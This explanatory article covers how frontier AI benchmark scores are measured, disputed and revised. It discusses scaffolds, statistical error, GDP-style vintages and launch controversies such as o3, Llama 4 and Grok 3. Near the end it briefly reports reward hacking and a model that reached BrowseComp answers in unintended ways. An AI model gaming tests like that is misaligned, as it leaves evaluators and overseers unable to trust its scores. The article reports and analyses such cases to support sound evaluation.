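# Measuring Current Frontier AI Capability: Benchmark Scores, Training Compute and How the Figures Are Revised

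## What the figures measure and why they get revised

A large AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a set of billions of numbers. Its developer sets those numbers through training, in which computers process an enormous body of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the numbers to improve the model's output. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability at a given date. Outsiders first judge a new frontier model by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that let people compare models. Sometimes they also have some indication of its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

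In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were new in September, make better examples because their figures have had three months to change. Companies also restrict access to some models. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The "public frontier" includes only generally available models, so it excludes Mythos.

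### Why nothing reads capability directly

A model's capability, in the ordinary sense, is everything it could do if prompted in the right way, and no test measures all of that. Training compute is an input, the amount of arithmetic used to train the model, and two developers can use the same amount and produce models of different quality. A benchmark score is a closer measure, but it is only the share of a particular set of tasks on which the model's answers satisfied a particular marking rule under the conditions of that test.

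Occasionally the marking rule affects a score more than anything else does. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of hard science questions on which blind guessing earns 25%. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, measured an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, at 15% over 16 runs. The model scored below chance because it often failed to write its answer in the required form, and the scoring rule gave no credit for those questions.

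With newer models, the bigger influence is the scaffold (many sources write "harness"), the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps during a test. The ARC Prize foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the same model's results in two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Astra scored at best 62.7% in the standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in a second scaffold, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% there.

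Both numbers are valid. The lower one comes from running every company's model in the same minimal scaffold, so it suits comparisons between models. The higher one is an estimate of what a customer could get from Astra using the memory features that OpenAI built for it. Because the score depends on the scaffold, a figure for Astra is incomplete without it.

### The order in which evidence arrives

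The developer's table of benchmark scores is published first. OpenAI released Astra's on 3 September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra* states in its small print that each score is the maximum at any effort setting, which matters for everything that follows. No outsider can produce scores on dozens of tests as quickly, but these scores come from the company selling the model.

Independent re-runs follow within hours or weeks. ARC Prize published its results on launch day. When Epoch AI runs tests itself, it uses the same documented settings for every model, repeats most runs several times and lets readers inspect most of the transcripts. Composite indices come next, once enough scores exist. The firm Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index, and Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale even across periods long enough for individual tests to stop distinguishing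 between them.

Evaluations on long tasks take more time. METR, a group in Berkeley, estimates how long a task a model can be expected to complete, measured by the time the task takes a human. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure a model some time after release or not at all.

Evidence from use comes last and is the hardest to interpret. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that real workplace tasks connect to other tasks, their goals shift along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. A launch announcement usually contains some early evidence from use. OpenAI's included a new result, which Astra helped to prove, that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart. The previous best bound was 240. This is a real achievement,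 but OpenAI chose which achievements to show, so the example can't be used to estimate how often Astra succeeds.

So the quickest evidence comes from the most interested party, and the most relevant evidence may arrive when the model already has a successor.

### Vintages

Economists have faced a similar problem for decades. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes an advance estimate of growth in gross domestic product (GDP) about 30 days after a quarter ends, long before all the underlying surveys and tax records are available. It publishes a second estimate at 60 days and a third at 90, then updates the series every autumn and overhauls it roughly every five years. From 2000 to 2024, the annual growth rate changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points, up or down, between the advance and third estimates (BEA, 2026, *The Reliability of BEA Statistics*).

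Estimates for individual quarters can change much more. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4%. Four weeks later the estimate was 4.3%, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The estimate for the last quarter of 2025 fell from 1.4% to 0.7% in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026), partly because new survey data lowered the estimate of health care spending. The chart accompanying Brown's article shows 0.2% for that quarter.

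A revision is the later figure minus the first one, so the revision for the third quarter of 2026 was +0.9 points. A vintage is a data series as published on a particular date. *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis* (Croushore, 2008) arranges vintages in a grid, with a row for each quarter and a column for each publication date, so each row shows how the figure for one quarter changed. Some figures are still being revised decades later. The first estimate of growth in US consumer spending for the second quarter of 1973 was 0.8%. By 1982 it was −1.3%, and in 2003 BEA changed it again, to −0.2%.

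When GPT-6 Astra launched, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index was at version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private test sets, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It published new scores in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a page dated 9 September.

| Model | Index at Astra's launch | Index, page of 9 September | Revision |
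|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Astra's predecessor) | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |

The scores in all three rows fell that week because the test became harder, not because any model got worse. The revision also changed the gaps between the models. In the first vintage, Astra scores no higher than the model it replaces and trails Fable 5.1 by about five points. In the second, it leads its predecessor by six points and ties for first place. Two people could quote the same index accurately a week apart and disagree about whether OpenAI had made any progress.

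Artificial Analysis also has a model page for Astra, which lists a score of 57. That number cannot go into either column without its date and index version. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of these scores, stores the date of each data pull for this reason.

### Five reasons a figure moves

Figures are most often revised because someone runs the same model on the same tasks with a different scaffold, prompt or level of effort. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol in July and described the outcome in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

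Correcting test errors means fixing a wrong answer key or an unreliable grader. Scores rose slightly when Artificial Analysis improved its grading in August, according to *Launching v4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026).

Changing the mix of tasks in an index changes what its average measures. For version 4.1 of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three component tests, removed one and changed the weighting.

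A change of scale alters the units or the zero point. Croushore's grid has a clean case: US output for the third quarter of 1965 is 613.0 in the vintages of 1966 and 3,214.1 in those of 2007, almost entirely because statisticians had moved the base year for prices. AI indices have equally arbitrary units, and their publishers often change scale and task mix together. Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index put the leading models at 50, where the version before had them at 73, according to The Decoder's report *New Artificial Analysis benchmark...*

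New information about an undisclosed quantity mostly changes estimates of training compute. If a developer reveals how many chips it used, or for how long, outsiders redo their estimate, but the model and its scores stay the same.

### News or noise

When a revision changes the scale or task mix, the figures need to be converted or the comparison started again. For other revisions, it is more useful to ask whether anyone could have predicted them. Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) asked this about US growth figures in *News or Noise?*, using data with constant definitions so that the revisions reflected only changes in the evidence.

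At one extreme, a first figure is the true value plus a measurement error, and later figures remove noise. At the other, it is the best possible forecast from everything known at the time, and later figures differ only because of news. A made-up benchmark illustrates both cases. In the noise case, a model's true score is either 60 or 80, with equal probability, and the first test run is 10 points too high or too low. In the news case, the evaluator uses all the available evidence to publish a best forecast of 60 or 80, and new evidence then moves the figure up or down by 10 points.

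| Case | First figure | Later figure | Average revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Noise | 70 | 60 or 80 | 0 |
| Noise | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| News | 60 | 50 or 70 | 0 |
| News | 80 | 70 or 90 | 0 |

If revisions remove noise, meaning measurement error in the first figure, then the first figure helps predict the revision, and a reader who sees a 90 should expect it to be revised to 80. If revisions instead reflect news, meaning information that wasn't available at first, the first figure doesn't help predict them, so it is sensible to accept it and allow for error in both directions. The spread of the figures is a second way to tell the two apart, because first figures are more spread out than later ones under noise (50 to 90, compared with 60 to 80) and less spread out under news.

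Mankiw and Shapiro studied growth figures for 1975 to 1982 and found that revisions seemed to reflect new information. The revisions were large, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points between the first detailed estimate of real growth and the final one. But early estimates, interest rates and share prices didn't predict them, and the spread of the growth figures widened with each new estimate. Mankiw and Shapiro acknowledge that their sample was small, and later results have been more mixed. Croushore's survey includes studies that found predictable GDP revisions in Japan and the United Kingdom. It also reports that the Federal Reserve changed its procedures after learning that revisions to its industrial production figures were predictable, and the predictability disappeared.

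Revisions to release-day AI scores are likely to be more predictable than revisions to GDP, because BEA has every reason to publish its best guess, while a launch table is partly an advertisement. Reporting the maximum over several effort settings also biases the score upward wherever the settings differ mainly by luck. In the scaffold that gave Astra its 99.9%, the six effort levels scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The best score came from "high", while the top level, "max", scored 98.6%. According to TNW, OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points. If so, a repeat of the best run would probably score somewhat lower. Scores can also be revised upward, since better scaffolds keep raising the scores of models already on sale, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol.

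### Saturation

A revision of a point or two matters a great deal once a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. It hardly matters while models are 30 points apart. Lee traces the scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The best model scored 43.9% when the test appeared in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and from 2024 every frontier model scored between 88% and 93%. The ceiling is about 93% rather than 100% because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

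OpenAI's launch table includes both a saturated test, GPQA Diamond, and an unsaturated one, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. All six models in the table score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, where Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash (95.3%) beats Claude Fable 5.1 (93.7%). Those scores are a poor basis for choosing between the two, because on Terminal-Bench 4.0 Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 19.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 55.8%.

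Benchmarks now saturate quickly. ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, and an early ranking cited by R&D World had the best model at 0.50%. Astra's results came six months later. When a benchmark yields a fitted estimate instead of a percentage, saturation greatly widens the margin of error. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

A saturated benchmark is still somewhat informative. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, argues that a test is worth having even if models max it out on the day it appears, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. That number is a lower bound on capability, and only for tasks like those in the test. ARC Prize makes the same reservation about its own games, which have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and declined to call Astra's near-perfect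 score proof of general intelligence.

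## Checking a developer's release-day scores against independent runs

A release-day score can mislead even when the developer measured it honestly, because the score appears in a table while the test conditions are often in a caption or deep in a separate document. Checking a score therefore starts with finding those conditions, before any outsider has run the model. The same conditions later explain many of the disagreements between developers and independent evaluators.

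### Reading a release table

A system card is a long technical document that some developers publish with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a summary table that includes these rows.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 81.2 | 80 | 79.2 | 64.6 |
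| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 56 (61) | 42 (45) | 52 | 37 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 52.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 | 22.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 90.0 | 89.2 | 90.42 | 92.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 60.9 | 57.8 | 56.6 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.0 | 63.8 | 63.6 | – |

A reader needs the answers to eight questions before using any score in the table. Anthropic answers all eight for Fable 5.1's 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 a few pages later.

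| Question | Answer for the 56% |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model? | Fable 5.1, with its public safeguards |
| Which set of questions? | The 66 tasks of version 4.0 |
| Which tools? | A command line in an isolated environment |
| How much reasoning effort? | Maximum |
| How many attempts? | 15 per task, 990 in all |
| Average, best attempt or majority vote? | Average |
| Which scaffold? | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in a pared-down mode |
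| Where do competitors' scores come from? | For GPT-5.6 Sol, the public leaderboard, with OpenAI's Codex tool at maximum effort |

The cell has a second number because it gives scores for two versions of the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model with different safeguards, and Mythos, which the public can't use, scored 61%. Most rows have a single number under a heading that names both, so a customer can't tell from the summary table alone which version was tested. OpenAI's launch material also includes a score from a version with different safeguards. OpenAI states that Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, came from a version without production safeguards.

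A benchmark's questions can change while its name stays nearly the same. ProgramBench, which asks a model to rebuild existing programs, has 200 tasks. Anthropic dropped 34 of them because the original programs did badly on the hidden tests, and lifted the six-hour time limit. Anthropic also had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a set of theoretical physics problems. Both sets of changes are defensible, but the resulting scores are not directly comparable with scores from the public versions.

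On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1 improves on Fable 5 by 3.1 points when neither model uses tools and by 1.2 points when both do. Comparing Fable 5.1's score with tools to Fable 5's score without them would make the improvement look like 7.2 points.

More reasoning effort sometimes lowers the score. On FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort, with 63.6%. The grader fails any edit outside the task's scope, and the model made more small, unrequested edits at higher effort. Anthropic compares that 63.6% with 64.9% for Fable 5 at a much higher effort setting, so the comparison uses each model's best-scoring effort level.

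The scaffold varies with the source of competitors' scores. In the Terminal-Bench rows, each company's model runs in that company's own coding tool. This is a fair way to compare products, but it can't separate the model's contribution from the tool's. Anthropic's own runs can also be checked against the leaderboard, because some older models appear in both. Opus 5 scored 52.3% in Anthropic's run and 51.8% on the leaderboard. Fable 5 scored 42.0% in Anthropic's run and 44.5% on the leaderboard, so using the leaderboard's figure for the old model would shrink Fable 5.1's improvement from 13.8 points to 11.3. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5 scored higher in Anthropic's run (24.7%) than on the leaderboard (21.4%). These figures give no reason to suspect that Anthropic ran its old model badly to make the new one look better.

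Scores in the same row sometimes can't be compared. The table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, from the release two months later, lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench. According to a footnote, the labs' scores come from different tasks.

### How much of a gap is chance

GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, has 198 questions. If they are a random draw from a large pool of similar questions, a model's score has a standard error, which is the typical distance between its score on these 198 and its score on the whole pool. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that scores 80%, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/198) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from roughly 74% to 86%.

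The gap between two scores is less certain than either score. If each score has a standard error of 2.8 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(2.8² + 2.8²), or about 4 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation only when two models differ by about 8 points or more. Most of the gaps people argue about at the top of this benchmark are far smaller.

Pairing the results by question can reduce the standard error of the gap. Both models answer the same 198 questions, and if they tend to miss the same ones, an unusually hard set lowers both scores and changes the gap little. Let *b* be the number of questions that only model A gets right and *c* the number that only model B gets right. With *n* questions, the standard error of the gap is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*.

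Suppose A gets 164 right and B gets 154, a gap of 5.1 points. If they disagree on only 20 questions, with A right on 15 of those and B on 5, the standard error is 2.2 points and the gap is probably real. If they disagree on 60, split 35 to 25, the standard error is 3.9 points, and pairing has barely reduced it. The calculation needs question-by-question results, which a release table doesn't contain. When only the two percentages are available, 4 points is a cautious estimate of the standard error.

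Repeating the test reduces only part of the error in a score. For example, a model might always get 138 of the 198 questions right, always miss 20, and get the other 40 right half the time, for an average of 79.8%. Luck on those 40 questions moves the score of a single run by about 1.6 points, and averaging 16 runs cuts that to 0.4 points. The choice of questions adds an error of about 2.4 points, which more runs do not reduce.

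The claim being tested determines which of these errors to use. An outsider who re-runs the same 198 questions should match the developer's average to within run-to-run variation, because the questions are identical. For a claim that one model is better at science in general, the error also has to include variation from the choice of questions.

Developers don't always make clear whether their error bars cover only reruns of the same tasks or also the choice of tasks. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for Terminal-Bench 4.0. Counting all 990 of Fable 5.1's attempts as separate questions gives the lower figure: √(0.56 × 0.44/990) = 1.6 points. But there were only 66 tasks, and the error for 66 questions with one attempt each would be about 6 points. The published figure is a sensible guide to the result of another run on the same tasks, but it is too small for a claim about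 command-line work in general. For Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks, Anthropic reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points. It explains that any given model solves two-thirds of those tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

### Three disputed announcements

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI previewed a reasoning model called o3 and announced a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI had built with OpenAI's funding. No earlier model had scored above 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025. Within days, Epoch AI published its own run, in which o3 scored about 10%.

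Chance doesn't explain the 15-point gap, which is about four times its standard error. OpenAI's score of 25% on 180 problems has a standard error of 3.2 points, and Epoch's 10% on 290 problems has a standard error of 1.8 points. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal scaffold or more computation per question, and noted that the two problem sets differed. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, then said that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products. An OpenAI employee described the released version as optimized for speed and everyday use.

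OpenAI had disclosed some of this. Its presenter attributed the 25% to aggressive use of computation at test time, and the December chart also showed a lower value for o3 that was close to Epoch's later result. The higher number was probably a real measurement of a system that customers never got. The gap between 10% and 25% looks small beside the 98% that OpenAI reported in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, the hardest section of FrontierMath. But a reader in early 2025 who took 25% as a forecast of the product would have overestimated its score by a factor of two and a half.

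When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, which put the model in second place. LMArena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site converts the votes into ratings. In the small print, Meta attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version". People who downloaded Maverick got a different version, and they soon noticed that the one on LMArena wrote longer, chattier answers with many emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version had been customized to appeal to human voters. The site published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, tightened its rules and added the public version, which entered at around 32nd place.

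Those two rankings belonged to different models, so no change of scaffold or prompt could have reconciled them. Meta had technically answered the first of the eight questions on my checklist, but in a place where few people would look.

xAI's launch of Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 turned on the number of attempts. Its chart for the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, put Grok 3 at 93% and OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort at about 87%. The AIME has two papers a year with 15 problems each, so that lead amounts to two problems at most. The top of Grok's bar, in a lighter shade, came from majority voting. The model had answered each problem 64 times, and its most common answer counted. The bar for o3-mini showed single attempts. On single attempts, Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini. OpenAI employees called the chart misleading, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of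 xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models with one another.

Majority voting can greatly raise a score without any change to the model. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, it scores 60% on average from single attempts, but the majority of 64 attempts is right about 95% of the time. Voting doesn't help on a problem that the model solves only 5% of the time if it usually makes the same mistake. Under a looser rule, pass@64, the model gets credit if any of the 64 attempts is right, which would happen 96% of the time on that problem. A customer could use majority voting, at 64 times the cost, but pass@64 is useful only to someone who can recognize the right answer among the wrong ones.

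### What moves a score in a re-run

A newsletter study by Epoch AI estimates how much each step of running a benchmark matters. On benchmarks where a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, the scaffold has the largest effect. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects, and tests check whether the model's code change works. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on it by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. Epoch found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models.

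The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, uses the same plain command-line scaffold for every model it tests on SWE-bench Pro, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The results are useful for comparing models, as are those from ARC Prize's standard scaffold. Running each model in its developer's own product makes results harder to reproduce, and adjusting a scaffold for each model risks tailoring the scaffold to the test.

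A model's score also depends on which company hosts it, especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch ran several of them on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, four times each, and kept everything else constant. It retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, a harsher policy than it applies to its published scores. Every model's score varied with the host. Some hosts refused requests because of heavy traffic, returned empty answers or cut answers off before they reached the advertised maximum length. In one case, requests for OpenAI's gpt-oss model went through an intermediary to Amazon's service, but the effort setting never arrived, so the model did equally well at low, medium and high effort.

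Hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the more established Qwen3. Evaluators want to test a model as soon as it appears, when hosting is least reliable, so the first independent scores for an open model are more likely than later ones to be too low.

Even the format of a request can affect a score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, between its own interface and the format most hosts support. The reported benefit of OpenAI's newer interface on SWE-bench Verified was up to 3 points.

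Prompts have become less important on simple tests. When Epoch ran gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures (a setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers), average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found an exception. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Chinese open-weight model scored 5–10% lower on high-school competition mathematics without the prompt that the developer recommended.

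Limits on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, can stop a model before it has finished. The largest gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens per answer for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, and some hosts set lower limits. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI allows 500,000 tokens per task, with input tokens counted at a reduced weight. Epoch allows 2 million, plus 20 million that the model re-reads from memory. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', and that its token budget, prompt and scaffold are likely reasons.

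Safeguards are a newer source of disagreement. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety filters could send a flagged request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators who used Anthropic's API without the fallback got refusals instead. They had to choose between a "pure" measurement of Fable 5 and a "practical" one that included refusals and substitute answers. If 8% of tasks count as failures, a simple average can fall by as much as 8 points for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page now includes the setting in its heading, "Max, Default Fallback".

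Epoch has also revised its own figures for similar reasons. On 12 February 2026 it replaced the scaffold, test environments and token limits of its SWE-bench Verified runs and re-tested the most important models. Scores rose significantly, according to the change log on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. The models had not changed, so the old figures had understated what they could do. The default chart now omits results from before the upgrade. METR's estimates also changed when it moved to new test infrastructure.

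Epoch AI leaves out some of the benchmark's tasks, but this has little effect on scores. It uses 484 of the 500 because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. Developers have left tasks out too. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch's omission could add at most 3.2 points, if a model solved all 484 tasks and none of the other 16. When Epoch calculated the actual effect for GPT-5 Mini on the benchmark's official leaderboard, the score changed from 59.9% to 59.8%.

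### How often developers' scores hold up

Epoch AI has tested whether developers overstate their results. For each of eight developers, it took the best model it had run on GPQA Diamond and compared its own average score with the published one.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
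| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by its standard error. No result was larger than 1, and statistical significance requires about 2. Even Llama 4 Maverick showed no significant difference, although the chat rating in the same release had caused controversy. Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

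However, the test is lenient, because its standard errors are about as large as the choice of 198 questions would produce, even though both sides used the same questions. A developer could have added 3 points to any of these scores without detection. Mistral's published score came from a third party that the company endorsed, which leaves seven scores that developers reported themselves. Six of the seven are higher than Epoch's, and on average the seven are 1.1 points higher. That is consistent with a slight upward bias, perhaps from choosing favorable settings, but it rules out large exaggeration for these models on this benchmark.

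Epoch AI clearly failed to reproduce an older score on the same benchmark. Anthropic claimed 65% for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, but Epoch measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch attributed the difference to settings but couldn't identify which ones, because evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

Agreement is harder to reach on agentic tests. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a blog post about the February upgrade, reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch's scaffold, while OpenAI reported 76.3%. That gap is nearly three times its standard error, even if the errors are independent. The post attributes the whole gap to the scaffold, but the evidence doesn't establish this, since the token limits and set of tasks may also have differed. SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its value for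 comparing frontier models because answers have leaked into training data, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) argues.

A different kind of disagreement emerged from government evaluations in 2026. In April, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI judged it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old, even though it used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond. CAISI's own scores show that the disagreement came from the choice of benchmarks.

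| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, not public) | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 46% | 32% |

On the first three tests the models are about equal, and on the last three DeepSeek's model is 14 to 17 points behind. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which counters the suspicion that an American agency picked tests on which a Chinese model would look weak. DeepSeek can't be blamed for leaving out PortBench, because CAISI built it and hasn't released it. The pattern could mean that DeepSeek concentrated on the kinds of problem found in public tests, that test material leaked into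 its training data, or that the model is weaker at the skills the last three tests require, and seven averages aren't enough to tell which.

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, followed the same pattern. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and the 2026 AIME, and agreed that the model was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release. Z.ai had also claimed, based on standard coding benchmarks, that its coding ability was between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, which tests moving programs from one language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, far below the 60% that CAISI had measured for the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai's claim and CAISI's result may both be accurate, since they rest on different tests. A company choosing a model for unfamiliar software work would learn more from PortBench, though it is a single test of one skill.

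### When the re-run is lower

Independent evaluators often fail to get the best out of a model, which researchers call under-elicitation, so a lower independent score does not prove that the developer inflated its own. Epoch's February upgrade is direct evidence of under-elicitation, and so are the 5–10% that GLM-5.2 lost without the right prompt. ARC Prize also got two very different results for Astra on the same games.

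A lower score on an independent re-run is stronger evidence of inflation when the outsider matches the developer's settings. As an invented example, suppose that one developer in ten inflates its scores, and that re-runs of inflated scores come out clearly lower 90% of the time. Suppose also that when outsiders use different settings, re-runs of honest scores come out clearly lower 30% of the time. Out of 100 developers, 9 inflaters and 27 honest ones would then have lower re-runs, so a developer with a lower re-run would have a 25% chance of having inflated its score. If the outsider matches the developer's settings exactly, an honest score should come out clearly lower only about 2.5% of the time, through bad luck, and the chance of inflation rises to 80%.

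So a reader who sees a lower independent score should first go back to the eight questions. If a difference in scaffold, effort or token limit could explain the gap, the next step is to rerun the test without that difference. Suspicion is reasonable if the gap remains when the settings match, or if the developer won't disclose enough for anyone to match them. It is also reasonable if the tested version was never publicly available and the announcement obscured this, as with Llama 4. Even then, the developer may have measured the score correctly but labeled it misleadingly.

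When an independent run reproduces a developer's score, it confirms that the model earns that score on that test, but not the broader claim that the developer attached to the score. CAISI's work on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 shows this.

### Which figure to record

The release-day score should stay in the record permanently, with its date and the answers to the eight questions, and later figures should go beside it. Developers also correct their own figures. Anthropic lowered one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, from 86.81% to 86.57% after improved checks found that the model had reached some answers in unintended ways. Sometimes a developer corrects only the description of the test conditions. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget"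 in the description of one test. The score needed no correction, but anyone who had tried to reproduce it with the stated limit would have used the wrong settings.

A fair comparison between models uses scores from one evaluator, one version of the benchmark and one setup, even if every score is lower than the developer's. The best estimate of what a model can do is the highest average over single attempts that anyone has obtained from the released version in a documented setup. If several setups score within a point or two of each other, their average is a better estimate, since luck probably raised the top score. If only the developer has reached that level, the figure is unconfirmed until an outsider comes within run-to-run error of it using the same settings.

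The preview version of o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath in December 2024, using heavy computation on 180 problems, and the released version scored 10% on 290 problems in April 2025. The 15-point difference isn't a revision, because the scores describe different systems. Only the second score belongs in a record of what the public could use.

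## Correcting for faulty questions, leaked answers and cheating

Both of those o3 scores come from the first version of FrontierMath, in which about two in five problems later turned out to be faulty. Rerunning the test with the developer's settings can't reveal the faults, because it reproduces the same misleading result. Faulty questions usually lower scores, while leaked answers and reward hacking raise them. In reward hacking, a model gets a task scored as passed without doing what the task asks.

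### The FrontierMath correction

The first version of FrontierMath had 350 problems. The 300 in Tiers 1–3 ranged from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the 50 in Tier 4 were research-level. A model answers by submitting a short Python function, and a program compares the function's output with a stored answer. If the stored answer is missing a minus sign, the program marks every correct solution wrong.

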